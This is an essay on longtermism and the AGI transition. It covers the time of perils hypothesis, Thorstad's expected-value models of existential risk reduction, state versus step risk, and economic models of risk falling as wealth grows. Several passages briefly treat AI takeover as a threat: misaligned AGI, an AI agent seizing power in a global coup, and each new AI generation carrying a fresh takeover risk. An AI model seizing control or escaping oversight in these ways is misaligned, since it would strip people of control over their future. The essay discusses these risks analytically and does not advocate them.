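# Longtermism and the AGI transition: which problems still matter for the generations after it

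## What does it mean to say that a problem matters only after AGI?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that how good our actions are depends mainly on that influence. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose choices matter far more for their effect on the rest of the teenager's life than for the pleasure they bring in the next few months. Much of their argument rests on how many people could live in the future. In one of the more modest futures they tabulate, people remain on Earth for about another million years at ten billion lives a century, for a total of 100 trillion lives, of which one ten-thousandth fall in the next hundred years.

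Many longtermists also believe that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, will settle most of what anyone can settle about the far future. This belief does not follow from longtermism itself. If it is right, a problem unconnected to AGI may still be terrible, and may still deserve money and effort, but it will probably have little effect on the far future. People who reason this way say that population decline, or property in outer space, matters only after AGI. They can mean two quite different things by this.

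### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the definition depends on whether humanity can recover, a war that killed most people alive would fall outside it if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

AGI could do an accountant's job, a manager's job and the job of the engineer who designs the next machine, whereas a calculator took over only one of the accountant's tasks. Some authors write "transformative AI" and mean much the same thing. The AGI transition is the period of years or decades in which developers build AGI and it remakes technology, the economy and the distribution of power. Cars are a precedent on a smaller scale. The first models changed little, and people then spent decades rebuilding towns, roads and the oil trade around them.

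An action washes out when its effects fade over time until they make no predictable difference to the far future. If someone gets a haircut this week instead of next, for example, the difference is obvious for a few days but undetectable a year later. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the AGI transition, describes the worry that effects will wash out as one of the most common objections to trying to improve the far future, as opposed to ensuring that there is one.

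The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives the present period. If this is true, there is reason to worry about the present period in particular. The hypothesis needs later safety as well as present danger, because a species that faced high risk forever would be unlikely to have a long future.

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it. For example, a firm that keeps twenty years of records in one supplier's format will probably go on buying from that supplier. Much can still change after lock-in. Forethought gives the example of a contest between the United States and China for global dominance after AGI. The winner's system of government might change many times, but the victory would still have narrowed what could follow. Extinction is the clearest case of lock-in.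 In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) are generally doubtful about influencing the far future, but they make an exception for extinction and other existential catastrophes because the mechanism of lock-in is strong and clear in those cases. They think most other proposals depend on much more speculative chains of cause and effect.

### Two claims in the same words

A slow problem is one whose main harm would come several decades or centuries from now. Population decline is the usual example. Spears and Geruso (2025), in *Depopulation and Longtermism*, calculate that if the whole world settled at the present US fertility rate, births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to about 20 million a year by 2350. If AGI arrives in the next couple of decades, the people who live through the worst of the decline will have AGI to help them, unless AGI has gone so badly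 that nobody is left. On this reasoning, the decline matters to the far future only if AGI comes late or fails to solve the problem.

This reasoning is common, though people often state it only briefly. In *Debate*, a 2025 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether depopulation is bad, one reader expected the problem to be fairly tractable by 2100 if it became a problem at all, and another thought AI would probably make up for the lost economic growth. Only the second relied on AI. Trust that later generations will cope is much older than any forecast about AGI, and it is a weaker reason to neglect a problem because later generations have often failed to cope. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the same forum about factory farming, makes a much bolder claim. It argues that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligent AI makes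 the world so strange that factory farms do not persist. The post argues that AGI would replace human labour and judgement as well as speed up technology. That is a reason to expect enormous change, but it does not by itself establish which human habits would end.

The phrase can also describe a problem that does not exist until AGI does. For example, nobody can reach another star system today, so a dispute over who should own one would be pointless. If AGI brings very rapid technological progress, settlement could become feasible within decades, and somebody would have to decide who owns what. Forethought lists the widespread settlement of space among the events that could have extremely persistent effects. One reason is that if defenders could always hold a star system against attackers, whoever held it first might keep it indefinitely.

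These two claims have opposite practical implications. If population decline matters only after AGI, that is a reason to work on something else, but if the division of star systems matters only after AGI, that may be a reason to start early, because the rules would have to be ready before the first ships were. Early AGI also makes population decline less important to the far future and the division of the stars more urgent, while a long delay does the reverse. The fact that a problem comes after AGI therefore justifies leaving it alone only if the people or AI systems who inherit it will still be free to solve it and will want to.

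Yet both claims assume that a short decisive period will be followed by a long, stable future, though they depend on different parts of that assumption. Setting population decline aside requires the decisive period to be short and to end before the decline does its damage. If AGI instead spreads unevenly through the world over a century or more, falling births will shape the transition itself. The case for caring about star systems depends on the stability that comes afterwards, because without it the first division of space would be redrawn, as most old borders have been.

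Societies have always been in flux, so history gives little reason to expect lasting stability. Forethought responds that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball still ends up in one slot. The analogy alone doesn't show that societies will settle, but Forethought also argues that technologies following AGI would remove the usual causes of upheaval, starting with the deaths of rulers. Even so, it estimates that the expected variance of the future's value will fall by only about a third this century. Most of that reduction comes from sources other than extinction or AI takeover (an outcome in which AI systems, not people, come to control the future).

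### Where the picture comes from

This idea is older than the current interest in AGI. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." That phrase now names the hypothesis that people living now have more influence over the long-term future than people at any other time. Parfit's reasons were the unprecedented speed of scientific change and the power humanity would gain to transform its surroundings, itself and its successors. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

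MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that Parfit states this claim in his published work without arguing for it. Parfit did offer one argument in a 2015 talk at Oxford. He said that a large asteroid could wipe out a species that lives on only one planet, so the time before people settle other planets is critical.

The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In a 1994 passage, he imagined a sequence that might unfold on many worlds. Life appears, intelligence evolves, and the inhabitants discover the laws of nature and soon find that they can kill on a larger scale than ever before. Some civilisations restrain themselves in time and survive, and the rest perish. MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, although Parfit first stated the idea ten years before this passage.

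Toby Ord defended this picture in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic test in 1945 and expects it to last no more than a few centuries, because humanity will either learn restraint or succumb as the risk accumulates. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He attributes a one in ten chance to AGI whose makers failed to align its goals with human ones, more than to all other sources combined.

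By Ord's figures, AGI is the largest single danger. The idea that AGI would also permanently determine the future has partly separate origins. MacAskill distinguishes the time of perils view from a "value lock-in" view, which he associates above all with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On the lock-in view, a future technology, most likely AI that surpasses human ability, will let whoever controls it, or the AI itself, keep their values in force indefinitely. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the task of preparing for such AI "probably the last challenge we will ever face". Someone could accept either view and reject the other, because the world might survive its dangerous centuries without locking in any values, or lock them in without first facing much risk of extinction. People who believe that AGI settles most of the far future usually hold both views.

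Recent writing on AGI describes a much shorter decisive period than Parfit did. Parfit and Ord wrote of centuries. Forethought assumes that AGI in our lifetimes is at least reasonably likely, and that many of the relevant technologies would then arrive within years or decades. This difference is crucial for slow problems such as population decline. By 2350, births might have fallen to a seventh of their recent number. That year could well fall within Parfit's decisive period, and a smaller population would then have to get through the danger. If the decisive period is over by 2060, the decline will hardly have begun. So a reader can agree with everything Parfit and Ord wrote about the coming centuries and still count population decline as a long-term problem. Setting it aside requires the additional claim that AGI will come soon and bring the decisive period to a quick end.

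### Three questions for sorting a cause

Three questions bring these considerations to bear on any particular cause:

1. Does its harm come before, during or after the AGI transition?
2. Does it change how the transition goes?
3. Would its effect survive the transition?

The first question is about timing, and its answer alone doesn't show whether a cause is long-term. Harm before AGI may have permanent effects, and harm after AGI may depend on decisions people make now. If the belief about AGI is correct, a cause counts as long-term when the answer to the second or third question is yes.

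The third question is about what Forethought calls persistent path-dependence: an effect that could easily have gone otherwise, lasts about as long as civilisation does, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. Surviving the transition is not enough. For example, a plastic bottle may survive it without meeting these criteria.

Suppose, for illustration, that a parliament passes a law this year to protect a forest for 200 years, and that the AGI transition runs from 2035 to 2050. If loggers are ready to clear the forest next spring, the law prevents harm before the transition. If pressure on the land builds slowly instead, most of the harm the law prevents would come after the transition, since 176 of the law's 200 years fall after 2050.

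The law would hardly change how the transition goes. A company might have wanted the land for a data centre, for example, but one could imagine a connection like that for almost any law.

It is harder to say whether the effect would survive, because either the statute or the forest could outlast the other. Ben and Lizka, who write about what AI means for animal advocacy, warn that an AI agent that seized power in a global coup would void the corporate commitments and government policies that advocates had won. A forest statute would be no safer. Even without a coup, laws and commitments made under the old political order might not hold under a new one. But the protection could last far longer than 200 years if a government wrote it into a constitution that AGI systems then enforced.

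A rich society after AGI could replant the forest's trees, but it could not bring back a beetle that lived nowhere else and had never been collected. The beetle's extinction would be permanent, but it would be hard to show that the loss predictably changes the value of civilisation over millions of years, unless one values each species' existence very highly for its own sake.

On these dates, the law does poorly as a longtermist cause, though it may still be an excellent law for the people who drink the water and the animals that live among the trees. It does poorly because we assumed that the transition comes in 2035. Its 200-year term is long enough, since Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the far future begins a hundred years from now, which would include the law's entire second century. If AGI instead arrives in 2200, the law will run for nearly nine-tenths of its term before the transition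 starts, and for most of that time its defenders will have only ordinary hazards to fear, such as a later parliament repealing it.

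## Why would one short period of danger decide how much the future is worth?

The belief that AGI settles most of the far future depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will later fall and stay low. People who want others to work on existential risk usually stress how high it is now. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that their case depends mainly on the lasting safety afterwards, and that without it the present danger counts against their case. If humanity faced a one in five chance of extinction in every century, saving it from this century's danger would only leave it facing the same risk in the next.

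Thorstad calls the view that risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism", and he uses a figure of 20%. This is close to Ord's estimate of one in six and to the 19% median estimate for extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. Thorstad grants longtermists their usual ethical assumptions, so the dispute is about arithmetic and facts. Those assumptions are that additional happy lives make the world better and that an action is as good as its expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability.

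### If the danger never ends

The mathematics goes back to Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), which found that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Adamczewski developed a simple model of the same subject in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017), and Thorstad built on both in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

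Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Suppose too that the chance of extinction in each century is always r, and that extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe. The chance of getting through this century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world, V, is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

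If r, the risk per century, is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v, where v is the value of one century. At r = 0.1% it is worth 999v. A constant risk works like a discount rate, since at 20% each century counts for a fifth less than the one before. Thorstad points out that this lets opponents of longtermism discount the far future without claiming that later people matter less.

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. Every term in the sum contains one factor for surviving this century, and that factor rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. The whole sum grows in the same proportion, so

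gain = fr/(1 − r) × V

On the simple model, V is v(1 − r)/r and the gain is fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Higher risk has two effects that cancel exactly. The programme prevents more extinction, but each extinction it prevents would have destroyed less, because humanity was unlikely to last long anyway.

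If we measure the cut in risk in percentage points, the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher, which weakens the pessimist's case further. Cutting a 20% risk by one point is worth a twentieth of a century's value, while cutting a 2% risk by one point is worth half a century's value. On either measure, making this century safer can't add more than v, the value of one century.

The value of one century is still large. If this century holds ten billion lives, then reducing its existential risk by a relative one-millionth is worth 10,000 lives. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some work on existential risk. He disputes the claim that such work has astronomical value, far more than anything one could do about poverty or disease.

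### Growth and lasting protection

Future centuries may be worth more than this one, because they may hold more people, who live longer and better. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth a hundred times as much. The gain from a cut of f becomes fv/r in the first case and fv(2 − r)/r² in the second. For a cut of one tenth in this century's risk, that gives:

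| Risk per century | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 500v | 5,000,000v |

Growth helps the optimist far more than the pessimist because the most valuable centuries are far ahead, and at 20% risk per century humanity has only about a one in ten chance of surviving the next ten centuries. Even cubic growth, which might follow if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, gives the future an expected value of just 60.5v at that level of risk. Exponential growth can make the expected value infinite if it outpaces the risk, but Thorstad thinks nobody should project it indefinitely. At 2.1% growth a year, world income per head would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

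These models all assume that growth starts slowly, and a sudden jump would change the answer. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that the solar system could support 10¹⁹ lives a century. If it filled at once and risk stayed at 20% a century, the expected number of future lives would still be 4 × 10¹⁹, about four billion times the number Earth supports in a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add a fortieth of that. Thorstad considers the immediate filling a concession to his opponents, because a region may hold far fewer people than it could support, and settling it would take time during which the danger continued. But someone who expects AGI to bring explosive growth within decades can reply to his argument without assuming that risk will ever fall.

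Perhaps we could instead make every century safer at once, for example by founding an institution that lasted as long as humanity. Cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would raise the value of the future from 4v to 4.56v. Cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, would add 45v. Nobody knows how to found an institution that could do this for thousands of centuries, and even then the gain would be modest.

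### If the danger ends

The time of perils hypothesis breaks the assumption of constant risk. Let the dangerous period last N centuries, each with risk r, and let q be the post-peril risk, meaning the risk per century afterwards. The value of the world is the value of the dangerous centuries, plus the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance of reaching it:

V = v(1 − r)/r × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − q)/q

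The formula for the gain stays the same, because humanity still has to survive this century to reach any later one. With r = 20% and f = 10%, the multiplier fr/(1 − r) is 0.02/0.8, so the gain is 2.5% of V.

Suppose two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. The dangerous centuries contribute 0.8v and 0.64v. The safe future is worth 9,999v, and humanity has a 64% chance of reaching it, so it contributes about 6,399v. The total is roughly 6,401v. The programme is worth a fortieth of that, or 160v, compared with 0.1v on the simple model. Less than 0.04v of the 160v comes from the dangerous centuries.

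If the danger lasts for 20 centuries instead, the chance of reaching safety falls to about 1.2% and the gain to 3v. If it lasts for two centuries but the later risk is 1%, the safe future is worth only 99v and the gain is 1.6v. Thorstad's figures for a cut of one tenth, with 20% risk during the dangerous period, run as follows:

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
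|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

For the future to be worth a great deal, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk must also be very low. Each additional dangerous century cuts the expected value of everything after it by a fifth, so fifty of them leave almost nothing, however safe the world later becomes. If the period is short but the later risk is 1% per century, the expected future is about a hundred centuries, which is longer than recorded history but far shorter than the millions of years longtermists have in mind.

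Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it only for a weekend. If they survive, they will probably have a long and happy life, so they should give up a great deal to survive the weekend. The second faces the same daily risk for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

If the period of danger is short, greater danger is also a stronger reason to act, as one would ordinarily expect. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth 160v if that risk is 20% but only about 20v if it is 2%. If the danger instead lasts for 20 centuries, the programme adds more to the chance of a safe future as r rises to 5%, but less as r rises further.

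The same arithmetic shows how much timing matters. Cutting the risk by a tenth in the first safe century would achieve little, because the risk would already be so low. Under the simple model, that cut would be worth 0.1v at the time, but humanity has a 64% chance of surviving to make it, so its value today is 0.064v. Cutting the risk by a tenth now is worth 2,500 times as much. If the world follows this pattern, a longtermist who works on survival should work almost entirely on the dangerous period.

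### Where the astronomical estimates came from

Longtermists have often arrived at huge numbers without stating any pattern of risk over time. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total, and concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this treats a recurring risk as a single gamble. If the risk is r per century, the total risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving those billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep its risk below two in a million per century, about one hundred-thousandth of the pessimist's 20%.

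Bostrom's reduction therefore looks small only because he states it as a change in cumulative risk. If the danger were permanent, no one could achieve it by making one century slightly safer. Every later generation would have to cooperate, and we can't monitor or punish those that don't. But if later centuries will be safe anyway, surviving the present danger is most of what it takes to survive for a very long time, so a small cut in this century's risk lowers cumulative risk by almost as much.

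Ignoring background risk causes a related error. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on biosecurity to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for another million years. At one of their estimates of the danger, two catastrophes in every hundred centuries, each life-year saved costs 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50, because people saved from a pandemic may soon die in another catastrophe. If he also assumes that the programme makes only the present century safer, the cost is $250. He estimates that the best work in global health saves a life-year for about $100.

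Suppose instead that the 20% risk lasts only for this century and then falls to 0.01% per century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is again about a million years. A life-year then costs 12.5 cents again, even though the programme protects only the present century. The longtermist case for funding work against pandemics therefore depends on the other dangers ending too, including the danger from AGI.

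### Why AGI is the candidate

Thorstad examines three ways in which risk might fall without AGI, through greater wisdom, greater wealth or the settlement of space. He finds none of them fast and powerful enough. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by placing civilisation under a single body able to manage existential risks, as Bostrom has suggested. He thinks the conceptual and empirical questions this raises are too difficult to settle within a paper.

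AGI could meet both conditions. It could make the period of danger short if the transition takes only years or decades. If the danger ended within this century, N would be 1, and reducing the risk by a tenth would be worth 200v. AGI could also keep the later risk low, because AI systems could keep looking for new pathogens or enforcing a ban on a weapon without growing old or losing interest, under whatever arrangement the transition left in place. Few other developments expected this century would plausibly do either.

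Some of the danger from AGI itself may also come only once, when people first build systems that could take control. But getting past that moment isn't enough. Subtracting Ord's one in ten for AGI from his total of one in six leaves about one in fifteen. If that were the risk in every later century, the future would be worth only 14v. AGI would also have to reduce unrelated dangers, and any it creates, until the total risk was hundreds of times lower. Whether it would is the subject of the next section.

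### What the model leaves out

In the model, humanity either survives a century and gets its full value, or dies out. Much of what people fear from AGI fits neither case. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, yet the model would count each century of it as worth v. Thorstad briefly notes in *High risk, low reward* that including such catastrophes may have interesting consequences, but would not make risk reduction more important. That seems right for the simple model, where any lasting catastrophe cuts off a future that would not have been long anyway. But it doesn't settle how to divide effort between preventing extinction and preventing tyranny.

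V doesn't account for smaller disasters either. A war that killed a quarter of humanity would not change V, but it might destroy a quarter of the future's value if the population never made up the loss. Thorstad himself cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades could affect the number of future lives by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would.

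Futures in which humanity survives could also differ greatly in quality. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can influence the far future by affecting which values, institutions and distribution of power become locked in, as well as whether humanity survives. In the model, improving what gets locked in would raise v in the safe centuries. A lasting 1% rise in v would be worth about 64v in the example with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%. That is less than the 160v from cutting the risk by a tenth, but it is of the same order of magnitude and depends on the same two conditions.

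A last difficulty is that the original model can't represent anything that requires periods shorter than a century, as Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* notes. This makes it hard to model a transition that might take ten years. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to include more varied patterns of risk and growth, and effects that last for different lengths of time.

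### Averaging over models

Nobody knows which of these patterns is true. A longtermist can therefore object that Thorstad asks the wrong question, and that we should weight each model's result by how likely we think the model is, rather than act only on the most plausible one.

Suppose someone is 99% confident that risk will always be 20% per century, and gives a 1% chance to a time of perils in which risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v on the first model and 160v on the second. The expected value is 1.7v, and about 94% of it comes from the model they consider almost certainly false. If they gave the time of perils a 10% chance, the expected value would be 16v. The time of perils accounts for more than half of the expected value whenever its probability is above about one in 1,600.

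The unlikely model adds even more to the expected value if we are unsure how low the later risk would be. The value of the safe future is roughly v/q, which grows without limit as the later risk, q, approaches zero. If someone spreads their credence evenly over every later risk between zero and 1%, the average value is infinite, even though each particular risk above zero gives a finite value. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to the St Petersburg game, a bet whose payoff is always finite but whose expected payoff is infinite. In practice, humanity could only ever reach a finite amount of space, which would probably keep the total finite, though it could still be enormous.

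However, averaging over these possibilities can raise the expected value of the future without raising the value of reducing risk this century. If risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century, the future is worth about 500v on average, because it is worth 999v in the second world. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 0.1v in either world. The first world has a lot of risk to reduce but little future to save, and the second has the reverse. Only a world that is dangerous now and safe later has both a lot of risk to reduce and a large future to save, so the objection requires some credence in a time of perils specifically, not just general uncertainty about risk.

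Thorstad can therefore reply that this credence needs an argument. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given people new means of destruction, and later technology will be more powerful still. We should expect risk to rise on that reasoning alone. The hypothesis also has to be true in a demanding form, in which risk falls by a factor of 2,000 and never rises again. If one century in every twenty were as dangerous as ours, the gain in the main example would drop from 160v to about 1.6v. Someone who gives the demanding form a credence of one in 100,000 gets only 0.0016v from it, which hardly changes the average.

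Thorstad might add that a tiny probability should not determine what we do just because the value at stake is vast. Philosophers call theories that allow this "fanatical", and he raises the worry in connection with infinite value. He also observes that if calculations of this kind have already overlooked several important factors, they have probably overlooked others, so an average over the models we have may be a poor guide.

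These replies succeed against a credence of one in 100,000 but are much weaker against one of 10%, which nobody would call fanatical. The two sides disagree about how likely the demanding form is. Thorstad's criticisms of wisdom, wealth and space settlement give some reason to think it unlikely, but they can't justify a credence of one in 100,000, because he leaves out the argument from AGI. Someone who thinks it even 5% likely that AGI would reduce risk quickly and keep it low should value the cut at about 8v, eighty times its value in the simple model.

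## Would AGI bring the danger to an end?

Applied to AGI, the time of perils hypothesis is that the AGI transition is unusually dangerous and that, if humanity gets through it, the world will be very safe for a very long time. The arguments for the first claim do little to support the second.

### One gate or many?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it accumulates over time. An asteroid is more likely to strike Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year for it to happen. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Someone who lives under an unstable cliff and crosses a rope bridge to get away from it is taking a step risk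 to escape a state risk.

The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. On this view, the first AI systems able to take control of the world will either do so or not, and humanity runs the risk once. A well-behaved AGI might also help people prevent pandemics and wars. This is why most of the danger can seem to lie in the transition to AGI, with little remaining afterwards.

The distinction also affects how fast humanity should go. Ord's figures imply about a one in fifteen chance per century of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AGI, or about 0.7% per decade. Suppose AGI would remove those dangers but carries a one-off risk of 10%. A ten-year delay is then worthwhile only if developers use it to get that risk below about 9.4%. According to *Superintelligence 27*, discussion notes on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought the state risks before AI were low compared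 with the step risk from AI, which was a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. The notes raise a reason for doubt in the Great Filter, the hypothesis that something stops nearly all life from spreading through the galaxy. If that obstacle still lies ahead of us, the dangers before AGI may be greater than they seem. AI takeover is a poor candidate for the obstacle, since an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread.

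But AGI may not be a single step. Developers build AI systems in generations, and each more capable generation could bring a new risk of takeover. If ten generations each carried a 1% risk, the total would be nearly 10%, and an eleventh would add to it. For the risk to come only once, an early, trustworthy generation would have to make the later ones safe, for example by testing them.

Other inventions may also be dangerous steps. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) discusses two models of this. In one, which the economist Chad Jones compares to Russian roulette, each new experiment carries some chance of catastrophe. In the other, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one. If each draw is equally dangerous whenever it happens, faster progress only makes the draws happen sooner. AGI could fit centuries of draws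 into a few years, but lasting safety would still require the dangerous draws to run out or something to make them harmless.

### How safe is safe enough?

If the annual risk of extinction stayed at one in a million, civilisation would have an expected future of a million years and a 37% chance of lasting that long. An even chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million, and a 90% chance would require about one in 9.5 million. Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century is equivalent to about one in 550 a year.

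Natural dangers probably don't rule out such a future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 a year. The estimate draws on the record of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive. Even at that upper limit, humanity would have about a 32% chance of lasting a million years if natural causes were the only threat. People would therefore have to make their own technology about as safe as nature.

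They would also have to keep the world that safe. If a world war broke out once every hundred thousand years, and each had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the ten wars in a million years would by themselves reduce the chance of lasting that long to about 90%. That would use up all the allowable risk, even if the world were at peace 99.9% of the time.

However, risk doesn't have to become tiny at once for humanity to have a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. The risks of all future centuries only have to add up to a finite total. If risk is 20% this century and halves every century after that, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If risk instead falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its original level in successive centuries, and so on, the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, though humanity still has about a 14% chance of surviving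 the first million years.

### Buying safety with wealth

The most developed argument for a lasting fall in risk comes from economics. As people grow richer, extra consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Some economists think pollution follows an "environmental Kuznets curve", rising as a country industrialises and falling once it is rich enough to clean up. In 2020 Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk would follow a similar curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth, and finds them consistent with the data.

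In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, technology makes some maximum level of consumption, A, possible, and society consumes a share x of it. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes. The annual risk is

δ = kA^α x^β

where k, α and β are constants. Better technology raises the risk unless x falls. A planner chooses x to maximise expected welfare and may discount later welfare at any rate. At first people are poor and the planner sacrifices nothing, so risk rises along with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner cuts x fast enough to bring risk down, although consumption itself keeps growing.

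This works only under two conditions. First, β must exceed α, which means that a society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. If it couldn't, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. Second, the value of additional consumption must fall quickly as consumption grows. If each doubling of consumption more than halves the value of the next unit, the risk eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely. If the value halves or falls by less, catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on the case where the value more than halves, which they think fits the evidence from macroeconomics.

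In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the annual existential risk today is 0.1%, the economy's potential grows by 2% a year, and risk peaks in about 25 years. In this scenario, humanity has about a 65% chance of never causing its own destruction. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress today would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten years of exposure. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

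However, the simulated risk falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 1,800 years to get from its peak to one in a million. AGI could shorten this, because the speed of the fall is proportional to the rate of growth. If AGI made growth ten times faster, the same fall would take about 180 years. Faster growth would help with state risks, but much less with the risk from building AGI, since the extra wealth would arrive only after AGI was built. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum thread about the earlier model, suspected that the argument for speeding through the danger fails if the peak risk is high enough.

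Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but raises two objections in *High risk, low reward*. One is that the model treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives his criticism, and in that model technology does raise risk directly. But the model assumes that spending on safety works well enough.

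His other objection is that nobody allocates the world's resources optimally. Safety for everyone is a public good, and each country would rather leave others to pay for it. The same simulation can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters, by dividing the world into twenty equal countries that each create a twentieth of the risk and ignore the harm they do to the other nineteen. These countries start sacrificing consumption for safety about a century later than the single planner would, and the annual risk peaks at more than 1%. They probably destroy themselves before they start spending heavily on safety, and their chance of surviving indefinitely is about 2%, compared with 65% under one planner.

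AGI could also interrupt this process. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which AI systems' values become fixed before anyone realises that growing consumption increases the danger. The systems might then underestimate the risk and never make the safety investments that the growth model predicts.

### Wisdom

Sagan and Ord thought that the danger arises because humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why civilisation would acquire such virtues soon or how they would reduce risk so much. He calculates that greater unity would lead a large country to consider the safety of at most twenty times as many people. The possible increase in patience also seems limited, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they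 are.

The example of the twenty countries suggests that Thorstad underestimates how much unity would help. Uniting them would multiply the weight each decision gives to survival by twenty. At any later date, the annual risk would be only about eleven times lower than without unity, but the chance of surviving indefinitely would rise from 2% to 65%. Wisdom doesn't have to provide the whole reduction if growing wealth keeps lowering the risk. But Thorstad is right that nothing in recent history makes such unity likely within a century. Anyone who expects it because AGI will give governments excellent advice must explain why governments would take that advice.

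### Distance

Settling other planets protects people from disasters that strike only one planet. If sixty settlements each faced an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all sixty in the same century would be negligible. Thorstad replies that the largest risks wouldn't be independent. Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, so removing both would hardly change his total of one in six. Hostile AI or someone carrying an engineered disease could follow people to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would have more time to prepare, but Thorstad thinks they won't exist for millennia.

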